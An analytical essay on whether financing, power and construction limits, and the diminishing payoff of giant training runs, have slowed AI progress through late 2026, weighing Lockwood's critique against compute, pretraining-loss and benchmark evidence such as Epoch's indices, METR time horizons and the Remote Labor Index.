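The example shows that a young company can raise far more than it earns, but it is less reliable as evidence for late 2026. Investors made these loans before share prices fell in the autumn. They also lent mostly because a richer company backed the borrower, and Google's parent now has negative free cash flow itself. One company can support a few such projects without much risk, but the partners in the chip deal hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

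Higher interest rates alone would do limited damage. If lenders charged three percentage points more on the full $38 billion for a gigawatt site, its annual cost would rise by about $1.1 billion, or 13%. The bigger danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all, which would affect smaller companies first. An article in The Information about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda describes capital as already the main bottleneck. These companies rent out GPUs and depend on outside money, so they know the financing market but also have a stake in how it is described.

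### Chips without electricity

Amazon has bought chips that it can't switch on. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), internal emails seen by Business Insider describe a plan to take about $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks in August and roughly $3 billion worth in each later month. Some of Amazon's US sites don't have enough power for them, so the company keeps racks in warehouses. One team complained that there was no clear forecast of when the racks would be installed.

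At Nesov's $4 million per rack, $5 billion would buy about 90,000 GPUs, nearly as many as the largest training clusters had in 2024. Not all of them went into storage. An Amazon spokesperson called keeping finished racks in a warehouse good business practice, which is defensible. If a chip is useful for five years, three months in storage wastes 5% of its life, or $250 million on a $5 billion delivery. Amazon may prefer that loss to having a powered building with no chips.

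The United States has enough electricity overall, but it is short of power at particular sites by particular dates. The 30 gigawatts that AI data centers may need in late 2027 equal about 5% of the country's generating capacity, according to Epoch AI. The same demand would take half of France's capacity and 90% of Britain's. The American shortage is hard to separate from construction time, because a finished building can't be used for training until it has a grid connection.

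### Which limit comes first

In late 2026, the first limit for the largest companies is the supply of finished buildings with power. Amazon's stored racks are the clearest sign, because a company short of money wouldn't buy chips months before it could use them.

Money could become the tighter limit in 2027 or 2028. Most of the largest companies have already used up the cash their businesses generate, and Alphabet wants to spend about 50% more next year. Growth now depends on investors who have just become more cautious. If they stopped investing, the effect on computing capacity would be delayed, because companies are already building the sites due by early 2028. But chips and other computing hardware make up about two-thirds of the cost, and companies can still cancel or postpone some of those orders. Rapid growth in AI revenue would put off the problem, perhaps for years.

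Neither limit yet determines the size of the largest training runs. The biggest sites can already support runs several times larger than any known so far, so companies training smaller models in 2026 are mostly doing so by choice.

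## Whether better models still need bigger training runs

Lockwood thinks companies are right to choose smaller models. He made the case in a May 2026 write-up of an eight-minute talk he gave to supercomputing specialists in April, with 90 minutes to prepare. He describes it as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. His argument deserves some weight because he helped run the kind of training he now advises against.

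### Lockwood's case

GPT-4's success in March 2023 persuaded OpenAI and Microsoft that a much bigger supercomputer would produce a much better model. Microsoft spent billions of dollars on the machine, and Lockwood spent a year supporting a very large training run at the company. The effort produced GPT-4.5, which Lockwood says "wasn't very good".

Running large training jobs was exhausting. Companies believed that better models needed the newest GPUs, so they relied on GPUs, processors and network cards that had barely been used in production. The hardware failed in ways nobody had documented, and engineers can't automate the response to an error message they have never seen. Specialists had to watch the run around the clock, because the GPUs cost money even when they weren't training. Lockwood knows few people who have done this work and would do it again. The hope that human-level AI was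 close used to keep them going, but disappointing models have probably weakened that hope.

The finished model was also expensive to run. Lockwood estimates that one copy of GPT-4.5 needed about 120 GPUs, compared with eight for GPT-4o. OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the public greeted it much as it had greeted GPT-4. Lockwood believes OpenAI trained this model on a smaller, older cluster, perhaps in less time. If so, a cheaper run did more for OpenAI than the giant one a few months later. Lockwood concludes that the gains from training huge models on huge clusters don't justify the effort and expense.

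Companies kept building huge clusters anyway. Microsoft's Fairwater design uses 450 megawatts and connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs for synchronous training. Amazon built Rainier with nearly half a million of its own chips to train Anthropic's models. Lockwood attributes this mostly to sunk cost. Microsoft bought its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, when GPT-4 was new, and expected to finish it in 2026. By then researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. Lockwood still sees uses for these clusters but doubts that anyone will be able to justify building even bigger ones.

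Lockwood now works for VAST, which sells data storage for AI clusters and so has a stake in what companies build. But Lockwood also says better model designs are making extreme storage speeds less important, a claim that does little to help VAST sell storage.

### Which steps are inference

Lockwood saw the operational problems firsthand, and Microsoft's and Meta's records of new hardware support that account. But the problems ease as hardware matures. Meta, for example, cut Prometheus's interruption rate by 99% in about a year.

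Lockwood infers the size of the first reasoning model's cluster from three clues. OpenAI released the model so close to GPT-4.5 that it probably trained the two on different machines, Microsoft hadn't mentioned a second giant cluster, and OpenAI never made a video about how hard the reasoning model was to train. The missing video is very weak evidence, but the conclusion is probably right because the new kind of training used little compute at first. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), companies had until then typically used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training (everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning) as for pre-training.

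The cost of serving a large model depends heavily on the hardware. Lockwood's 120 H100s would have 9.6 terabytes of memory spread over 15 servers, while one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks has 14 terabytes. A model that was awkward to serve in early 2025 could therefore fit in a single rack about a year later. Nesov thinks Nvidia's racks will be too small for models with tens of trillions of weights until 2028 or 2029, so Lockwood's objection may apply again when models next grow.

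Lockwood also says that the scaling laws failed at this point and that the industry then redefined them. But *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that scaling laws predict training loss, and Lockwood gives no evidence that GPT-4.5 departed from the predicted loss. The expectation that customers would find a lower loss worth the price did fail. That matters a great deal to a company deciding what to build, but it doesn't show that the scaling laws failed.

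Sunk cost can explain why Microsoft finished Fairwater, but not the decisions companies made after GPT-4.5 disappointed them. Meta's Prometheus had no working computers in September 2025, seven months after GPT-4.5's release, and Meta is still expanding it. Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion in 2027. But the same data centers also serve customers and run experiments, so these investments don't show that the companies want bigger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models.

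### Whether one disappointing model is enough

GPT-4.5 is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI compared a large model without reasoning training to smaller models with it, so the models differed in both size and training method. GPT-4.5 also used only ten times the training compute of GPT-4. The usual increase between GPT generations is a hundredfold, which is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so about half the usual improvement would have been normal. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, notes that no company had yet gone a hundredfold beyond GPT-4, only 10 to 25 times.

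Other models that Lockwood doesn't mention also support the case. Meta never released Behemoth. Transformer reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, which would multiply it by 56 over the same period, so for most of that time the biggest models were not the best ones.

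A fairer test would be a model that is larger and also has the best training methods of its time. According to the forum discussion, the first such models were probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which appeared only in late 2025. Nesov thinks both have several trillion weights, and analysts at SemiAnalysis called them the two best models in the world at the time. Google and Anthropic haven't published the sizes, but if these outside guesses are right, size helped as soon as companies combined it with reasoning training.

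### Shorter runs on more GPUs

Lockwood bases his claim that companies now prefer short runs of medium-sized models on a small sample he happened to have, which may not include the leading laboratories. Some known runs were much longer. Reflection trained Beam for about three weeks, and ByteDance trained one model on 9,600 GPUs for three months.

Developers who want shorter training runs have a reason to avoid very large models, but they may still need very large clusters, because cutting a run from a month to three days takes ten times as many GPUs, all connected to each other. Lockwood accepts this and lists shorter runs among the uses for the clusters already under construction.

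A company can go only so far in this direction. Each of Llama 3's 128 replicas processed 16 passages of text per step. With ten times as many replicas and the same total amount of text per step, each would get fewer than two passages, too few to keep all sixteen stages of the model busy. Meta could have kept giving every replica 16 passages, but that would have made the batch ten times larger, and beyond some point a model learns less per token from a larger batch. A large model can use a giant cluster more easily than a medium-sized one because each of its replicas is spread over more GPUs.

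### What reinforcement learning can replace

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best evidence that a company can improve its models without a bigger training run. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

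Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical company that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older kinds of post-training. If the company spent the same $2 million on post-training with the new reasoning methods, it could get the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure that varies with the test.

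OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and had both advantages. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the spare compute for experiments, and a larger model needs more of all three. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. The smaller final training run didn't make development cheaper overall. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

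Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary because compute for reinforcement learning was growing fast, by one estimate it cites tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training, it would match pre-training in eight months at that rate. Tripling post-training at the start adds 2% to the cost of a model, but tripling it once it makes up half of the cost doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore wrote in September 2025 that such growth could probably not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

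Returns to reinforcement learning also diminish. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* explains that researchers predict the result of a large run by fitting an S-shaped curve to the accuracy of smaller ones. The curve levels off at an estimated peak. A model often makes about 80% of its gain in the first few steps. Once it is near its peak, more of the same training adds little, and the company has to change something else, such as the tasks or the underlying model.

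AI companies spend heavily on new tasks for training their models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who writes about AI and is not affiliated with SemiAnalysis, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where models learn skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He sees the need to teach skills one by one as a sign that models still learn much less flexibly than people.

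Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, the share of training tasks the model solved rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps. So did the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that training hadn't narrowed the range of approaches it tried. Accuracy also rose on tasks not used in training.

### More computing for each answer

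A company can also improve a trained model's results by letting it work longer on each question. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to do this, but longer answers cost more every time someone uses it. Meta therefore rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers and penalized it for long reasoning. On some tests, including a math competition, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its answers lengthened.

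Longer reasoning also makes people wait. Muse Spark's Contemplating mode instead has several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel. Meta reports that this mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

Companies can use more computing per answer instead of more training when a few hard questions are worth a high price. For a service with a billion users, a better-trained model that needs less reasoning per answer may be cheaper overall. Rising use therefore gives companies a reason to spend more on training.

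### Better methods and better data

Meta says that nine months of changes to its model design, optimizer and choice of data now let it match the capability of Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller relative of Behemoth, with less than a tenth of the compute. It measured this by training a series of small models with the new methods and fitting a scaling law to the results.

Magic, a small company, reports an even larger gain. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that predicted text as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Training the model cost about $500,000. The advantage ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on math problems. These figures measure only text prediction, and good prediction doesn't guarantee a useful product.

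Most of the efficiency gain in public pretraining has come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained models on combinations of the best public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains are independent, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. But the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, and the leading companies' unpublished methods may have improved faster.

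Small experiments can miss gains that appear only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. When methods behave this way, a company needs large runs to get the full benefit of its research.

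Better methods don't remove the reason to use more compute either. If they make each operation *m* times as productive, the scaling law becomes:

> loss = E + k × (m × C)^(−a)

Suppose a run ends with a loss 0.32 above the minimum *E*, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining gap. Methods that are ten times as efficient reduce the gap to 0.26 with the same compute. Also using ten times as much compute reduces it to 0.20. A company that saves on training can keep the money or spend it on a better model, and competition pushes it to spend.

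After matching DeepSeek's model, Magic trained another with roughly ten times as much compute, for about $4 million. The new model predicted all three kinds of text better, though this increase in compute helped less than the previous one.

### The compute behind the leading models

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 10^25 | the usual outside estimate, rounded |
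| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about ten times GPT-4's | OpenAI's stated aim |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5×10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | less than GPT-4.5's | Epoch AI's judgment |
| Leading models of 2026 | about 10^27 | Nesov's guess |

No leading company has published a training compute figure for 2026. In autumn 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he didn't expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. He thought companies could make models a hundred times larger every three years, because that requires compute to grow roughly fivefold a year, while doing so every two years would require tenfold annual growth.

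If Nesov's guess is right, the hundredfold step came earlier than You expected and roughly when the fivefold trend would have put it, around March 2026, three years after GPT-4. In that case, companies would have used the cheap gains from reasoning in 2025 and returned to larger runs once they had the hardware. This conclusion would change if the guess is off by a factor of three in either direction, and some of the 10^27 may have gone to reinforcement learning.

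### The case for a larger base model

OpenAI has since published much better evidence on pre-training. In November 2026 it released the log-perplexity (the loss, so lower is better) of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. A base model is a model after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. On those trend lines, OpenAI's base models improved more in nine months of 2026 than in the three years before.

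In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation that pre-training still works. They rule out a plateau at OpenAI. Outsiders couldn't have seen the acceleration when Lockwood gave his talk, only about two months after it began. But the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs, because better methods, better data or more code in the training text would also have lowered the loss. OpenAI also chose smaller models for part of the slow years, so some of the acceleration may be a return to the size it could have used earlier.

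Meta links its latest improvement directly to size. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, and Lee and colleagues write that the added capacity there allows larger models and longer inputs than were practical before. *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares the larger version, Muse Wonder Full, with the earlier Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's researchers gave each model different amounts of reasoning time and tested it on the kinds of tasks they had targeted in post-training and on kinds they hadn't. Both models did better on both sets when they reasoned for longer. But when the two models scored the same on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the others.

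Meta concludes that post-training carries over better to new tasks when the base model is larger and stronger. The comparison is consistent with that but doesn't show that the base model caused the difference, because the two models may also differ in their data and post-training. Meta has also spent billions on Prometheus and would like to show that it was worthwhile. Still, a company can't easily make a model good at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks by adding practice environments one at a time.

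There is also a mathematical reason to expect reinforcement learning to work better on a stronger base. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the grader reports only success or failure, the most that one attempt can teach it is:

> information in bits = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail grade provides the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. When the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each grade provides only 0.08 bits, so the company needs about twelve times as many attempts to get the same information. If the model never succeeds, the grades provide no information. Better pre-training helps the model succeed at hard tasks more often, which makes each attempt at them more informative.

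Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said in 2025 that pre-training isn't dead but is "just waiting for reasoning to catch up", according to Transformer. At the time, reasoning could still be improved with relatively little extra compute. McGrew's argument was that once each further gain in reasoning required ten times as much compute, as in pre-training, companies would have reason to invest in both again.

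### Why longer tasks haven't visibly slowed progress

Reinforcement learning should become less efficient as tasks get longer. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may have to finish an entire project before it is graded. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a single attempt at the hardest tasks takes more than a million tokens and yields less than one bit of information. Per FLOP, that is roughly a millionth of what pre-training provides.

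In the spring of 2026, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* offered prize money for an explanation of why progress had been fast despite Patel's reasons to expect a slowdown. One was the length of tasks. Another was that OpenAI had increased the compute for reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and its second generation of reasoning models, and nobody could immediately do that again.

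Goedecke gives three reasons in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, one of which is that companies may be getting far more out of the GPUs they have. Goedecke thinks the efficiency of complicated software depends less on brilliant ideas than on avoiding silly mistakes. In one story about GPT-4's first training run, the software added up many small numbers in a 16-bit format, which gives badly wrong answers when the total is large. Fixing a few errors like that could more than offset the extra computing needed to train on longer tasks.

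Goedecke also doubts that people can judge the pace of AI progress. People easily notice when a model is less intelligent than they are, because they see its mistakes, but they have much more trouble telling how far a model has surpassed them. GPT-4 seemed a huge advance over GPT-3 partly because it crossed the range of intelligence that people judge well, so a real slowdown since then could have gone unnoticed.

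The third reason is that a model's usefulness depends on more than intelligence. Goedecke points to October 2025, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began completing complex tasks reliably from start to finish. Better working memory, more practice with basic tools or more persistence could explain the change. Researchers at Apple had once concluded from models' failures at long versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a disk puzzle, that the models reasoned poorly. Goedecke thinks the models recognized that the solution would take hundreds of steps and did not attempt it. He suspects that practice on long tasks has since made models less likely to give up.

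The first and third reasons are plausible, but Goedecke has no measurements for either and admits that probably nobody, even inside the companies, knows how much compute bugs waste. The second explains why people might miss a slowdown, not why progress would stay fast, and OpenAI's loss figures don't depend on anyone's impressions.

As the third reason shows, counting bits ignores how useful each bit is. A bit about whether a long program works can be far more useful than a bit about which word comes next in an ordinary sentence. A model that learns persistence from one long task, for example, can apply it to thousands of others. And a method that always needs a million times as much compute per bit doesn't by itself slow progress. It would do so only if the compute needed per bit kept rising faster than companies add compute and improve their methods.

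Patel's second reason is harder to answer. Reinforcement learning began as such a small part of training that companies could expand it a hundredfold without a much bigger cluster, but they can do that only once. Epoch AI estimated that this fast growth would end around late 2026. OpenAI's base models began to improve faster in February 2026, so stronger pre-training may have begun to account for more of the progress before the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

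## Whether model improvement has slowed

If trouble with giant clusters were slowing AI progress, measurements of what models can do should show it. On a scale where progress has followed a straight line, a slowdown would appear as a series of new models that all fall below the line. One weak release isn't enough evidence of a slowdown, and neither is a month or two without a new record, because companies release models at irregular intervals.

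The score on a single test is a poor measure of whether model improvement has slowed. It stays near zero while the test is too hard, climbs quickly through the middle and levels off near 100%, even if the models improve at a constant rate. Researchers therefore combine many tests into one index, measure how long a task a model can complete, or check how often its work is as good as a paid professional's.

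### Combined indices

A combined index estimates each model's ability, *θ*, from the questions it gets right. Each question has a difficulty, *b*, and a number *a* that describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds an index of math tests this way, using the formula:

> chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

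A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Researchers can add harder questions when the old ones become too easy, and ability scores stay comparable as long as enough models have answered both sets.

Epoch AI's general index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The average rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models hides a lot of variation. These rates come from the individual scores that Epoch AI publishes:

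| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 147.1 (o3) | 17.6 |
| April to October 2025 | 147.1 (o3) | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 6.8 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 18.2 |

The measured rate of progress fell by more than half in the middle period, then returned to its earlier level. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so rates over half a year are unreliable.

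The scores end in mid-August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Google released Gemini 4. At that point, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for two months, and the trend line had risen two points above its score. That gap is within the normal scatter, and o1's record, set in December 2024, lasted more than three months. If the trend has continued, a model that sets a record in early December should score about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. A best score below 165 at that point would be the first real sign of a slowdown on this measure.

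GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the index, about two points above the trend for models without reasoning training. It still looked weak because o1, a reasoning model, had reached 142.7 two months earlier.

A second index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, includes the newer models. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's model of that name 53 points, level with GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous large model scored 30 about seven months earlier. But Google had fallen behind, so much of that jump was catching up, and it is weak evidence of how fast the leading companies are improving their models.

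### How long a task a model can complete

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

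GPT-5's horizon, for example, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. This refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, time horizons doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. That is nearly elevenfold growth a year, and would have raised a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 to about 14 hours by May 2026. That month, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At the time, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*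 had no figures for several newer models, including GPT-5.5.

The measure has therefore reached its ceiling. METR (2026) had already expanded its set of tasks in January, but even the larger set contained relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown by then, but its data can't show whether growth continued at the same rate through the rest of 2026.

### Paid work

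The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

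Part of this sixteenfold rise comes from the percentage scale. The rise is still hard to reconcile with a slowdown starting in 2025, because within 13 months the best agents went from failing almost every project to matching a professional on two in five.

### Signs that progress has sped up

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures (its general index, METR's time horizon and the math index), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as steeply. Most of the other curves could only stay straight or bend upward, so the study was better suited to finding acceleration than slowing, although the paired lines could have shown slower improvement among the newer reasoning models.

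The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

The estimated date of the speed-up depends on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the top score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. It also found that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

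A second speed-up may have begun in October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising about 15 points a year and were now rising about 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ratio of the new rate to the old as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

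METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The record score rose by 12.8 points a year up to GPT-5 Pro and by 18.2 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5, also a ratio of 1.4. If the second period runs to mid-August, the ratio drops to 1.1. The public evidence for a second speed-up is therefore weak, but the evidence against a slowdown is much stronger.

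METR doesn't think a change in the growth of training compute can explain Anthropic's faster pace, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, but calls that guess very uncertain. Outsiders can't check either judgment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

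### Google DeepMind's steadier account

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. It also found that AI has automated some parts of the work but people remain involved. Decrypt reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

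Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on that index. Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and more investment by the organization, not to AI speeding up the research. If that is right, the score is direct evidence that extra compute still improves models, although the company may have used some of that compute for reinforcement learning or experiments rather than a larger pre-training run.

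By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Neither of Google's two accounts describes a slowdown, and they may cover different months. Both could also be true if AI now does work that Google would otherwise have needed more staff for, which would keep progress on trend but not above it. An index is better evidence than an interview also used to explain a faster release schedule.

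### Worn-out tests

Once models score close to the maximum on a test, it usually makes progress look slower than it is, since even a far better model can't score above 100%. METR's 16-hour limit has the same effect. Critics often say that rising scores mean little because models have nearly reached the maximum on the tests, but that would be a good reason to distrust a flat graph, and the main graphs haven't flattened.

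A more serious problem would be companies training their models to do well on the tests. METR says Anthropic's speed-up may be larger than the industry's because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to public benchmarks than its competitors do. The other possibility is that Anthropic's older models scored lower than they should have, which would exaggerate the company's later gains.

OpenAI's losses on its own private code, which also fell faster in 2026, are less open to this objection.

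### More computing for each answer

A model can also score higher because it reasons for longer, which could hide a slowdown in what training achieves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that scores on TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, kept rising even when AISI allowed ten times as many tokens as public evaluations usually report. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the computing an agent needs grows in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. This holds even for the successful attempt at each task that used the least computing. AISI has tested the pattern only on cybersecurity and software tasks.

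If horizons lengthen elevenfold in a year, a task at the limit of what models can do needs about eleven times as much computing as one did a year earlier. That would soon become unaffordable if computing costs and model efficiency stayed the same.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a fall of over 80-fold a year.

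A 13-fold fall in cost would slightly more than cancel an 11-fold rise in computing per task. The comparison is rough, because the cost estimate comes from benchmark questions and the computing estimate comes from long software tasks. Still, it suggests that companies haven't achieved longer horizons simply by spending more on each attempt. Cheaper answers must come partly from better training, since a model that is smaller or produces shorter answers has to learn to get the same result.

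The newest models vary widely in how many tokens they use. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while GPT-6 Astra reached the same score with 27,000. At full price, a task costs $3.98 on Gemini 4 Argon and $3.26 on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point less for about $0.74 per task. The last point or two at the frontier can therefore multiply the cost of a task several times, which a graph of top scores doesn't show.

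OpenAI's base-model losses again provide a check, because base models don't reason before they predict the next token. If longer answers had masked weaker training, those losses should have stopped improving.

### Tasks that software can check

The best-documented gains are in programming and math, where software can check the answers. That makes both fields ideal for reinforcement learning, and companies have worked hard on them. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up similarly. Redwood Research likewise limits its claim about very large software projects to those that are cheap and easy to verify.

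METR's follow-up work partly supports this objection. Models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when software ran a fixed test, and they did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones. METR also measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting points. A field can therefore be far behind programming and still improve about as fast.

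The Remote Labor Index is the most useful counterexample, because human judges assess finished work. But its freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear end product, which much office work doesn't have. No comparable trend line exists for jobs that depend on months of context or on dealing with colleagues, so slower progress on that work could go unnoticed.

### The delay between building and results

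Today's models reflect decisions that companies made years ago. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and training and testing a model takes several more months. A company that decided on a new site in November 2026 would probably release a model trained on the finished cluster around mid-2029, or earlier if it began training on part of the site. OpenAI's Abilene site was due to reach its full planned size only in November 2026, so models trained on all of it should appear in 2027.

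Strong results in 2026 therefore can't rule out a slowdown caused by money, power or construction. They are better evidence about engineering trouble, because GPU failures and bad runs affect clusters already in use, so their effects should show up in models within months. Companies have trained on clusters of about 100,000 GPUs since 2024, and the index has risen faster since then. The gains from reinforcement learning could have hidden some damage, but it can't have been large enough to slow progress overall.

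Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed once. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models improved faster after that slowdown. But the sixfold growth reflects a rush to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release, and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, so the slowdown doesn't show what happens when training runs stop growing.

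### What would happen if compute grew more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker try to answer that question in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the methods, and researchers need compute for the experiments that improve the methods. Slower growth in compute therefore does damage twice. Both compute and horizons grew at roughly constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this the authors derive that the two growth rates must be proportional:

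> growth rate of the time horizon = k × growth rate of training compute

In a forecast based on OpenAI's projections of its own compute, models complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than they would if the trend simply continued.

The same rule gives a rough idea of what the slowdowns discussed so far would do to the 50% horizon. The table assumes that fivefold growth in compute goes with a doubling every 3.5 months, and counts a working month as 167 hours:

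| Yearly growth in training compute | Horizon doubles every | Time to go from 16-hour to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (the trend since 2020) | 3.5 months | 1 year |
| 3.6-fold (runs stop getting longer) | 4.4 months | 1 year 3 months |
| 2.2-fold (about half the trend on a logarithmic scale) | 7.1 months | 2 years |
| 1.4-fold (Nesov's rate after budgets stop growing) | 16.7 months | 4 years 9 months |

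In this model, a limit on the length of training runs would have little effect, but an end to budget growth would have a large one.

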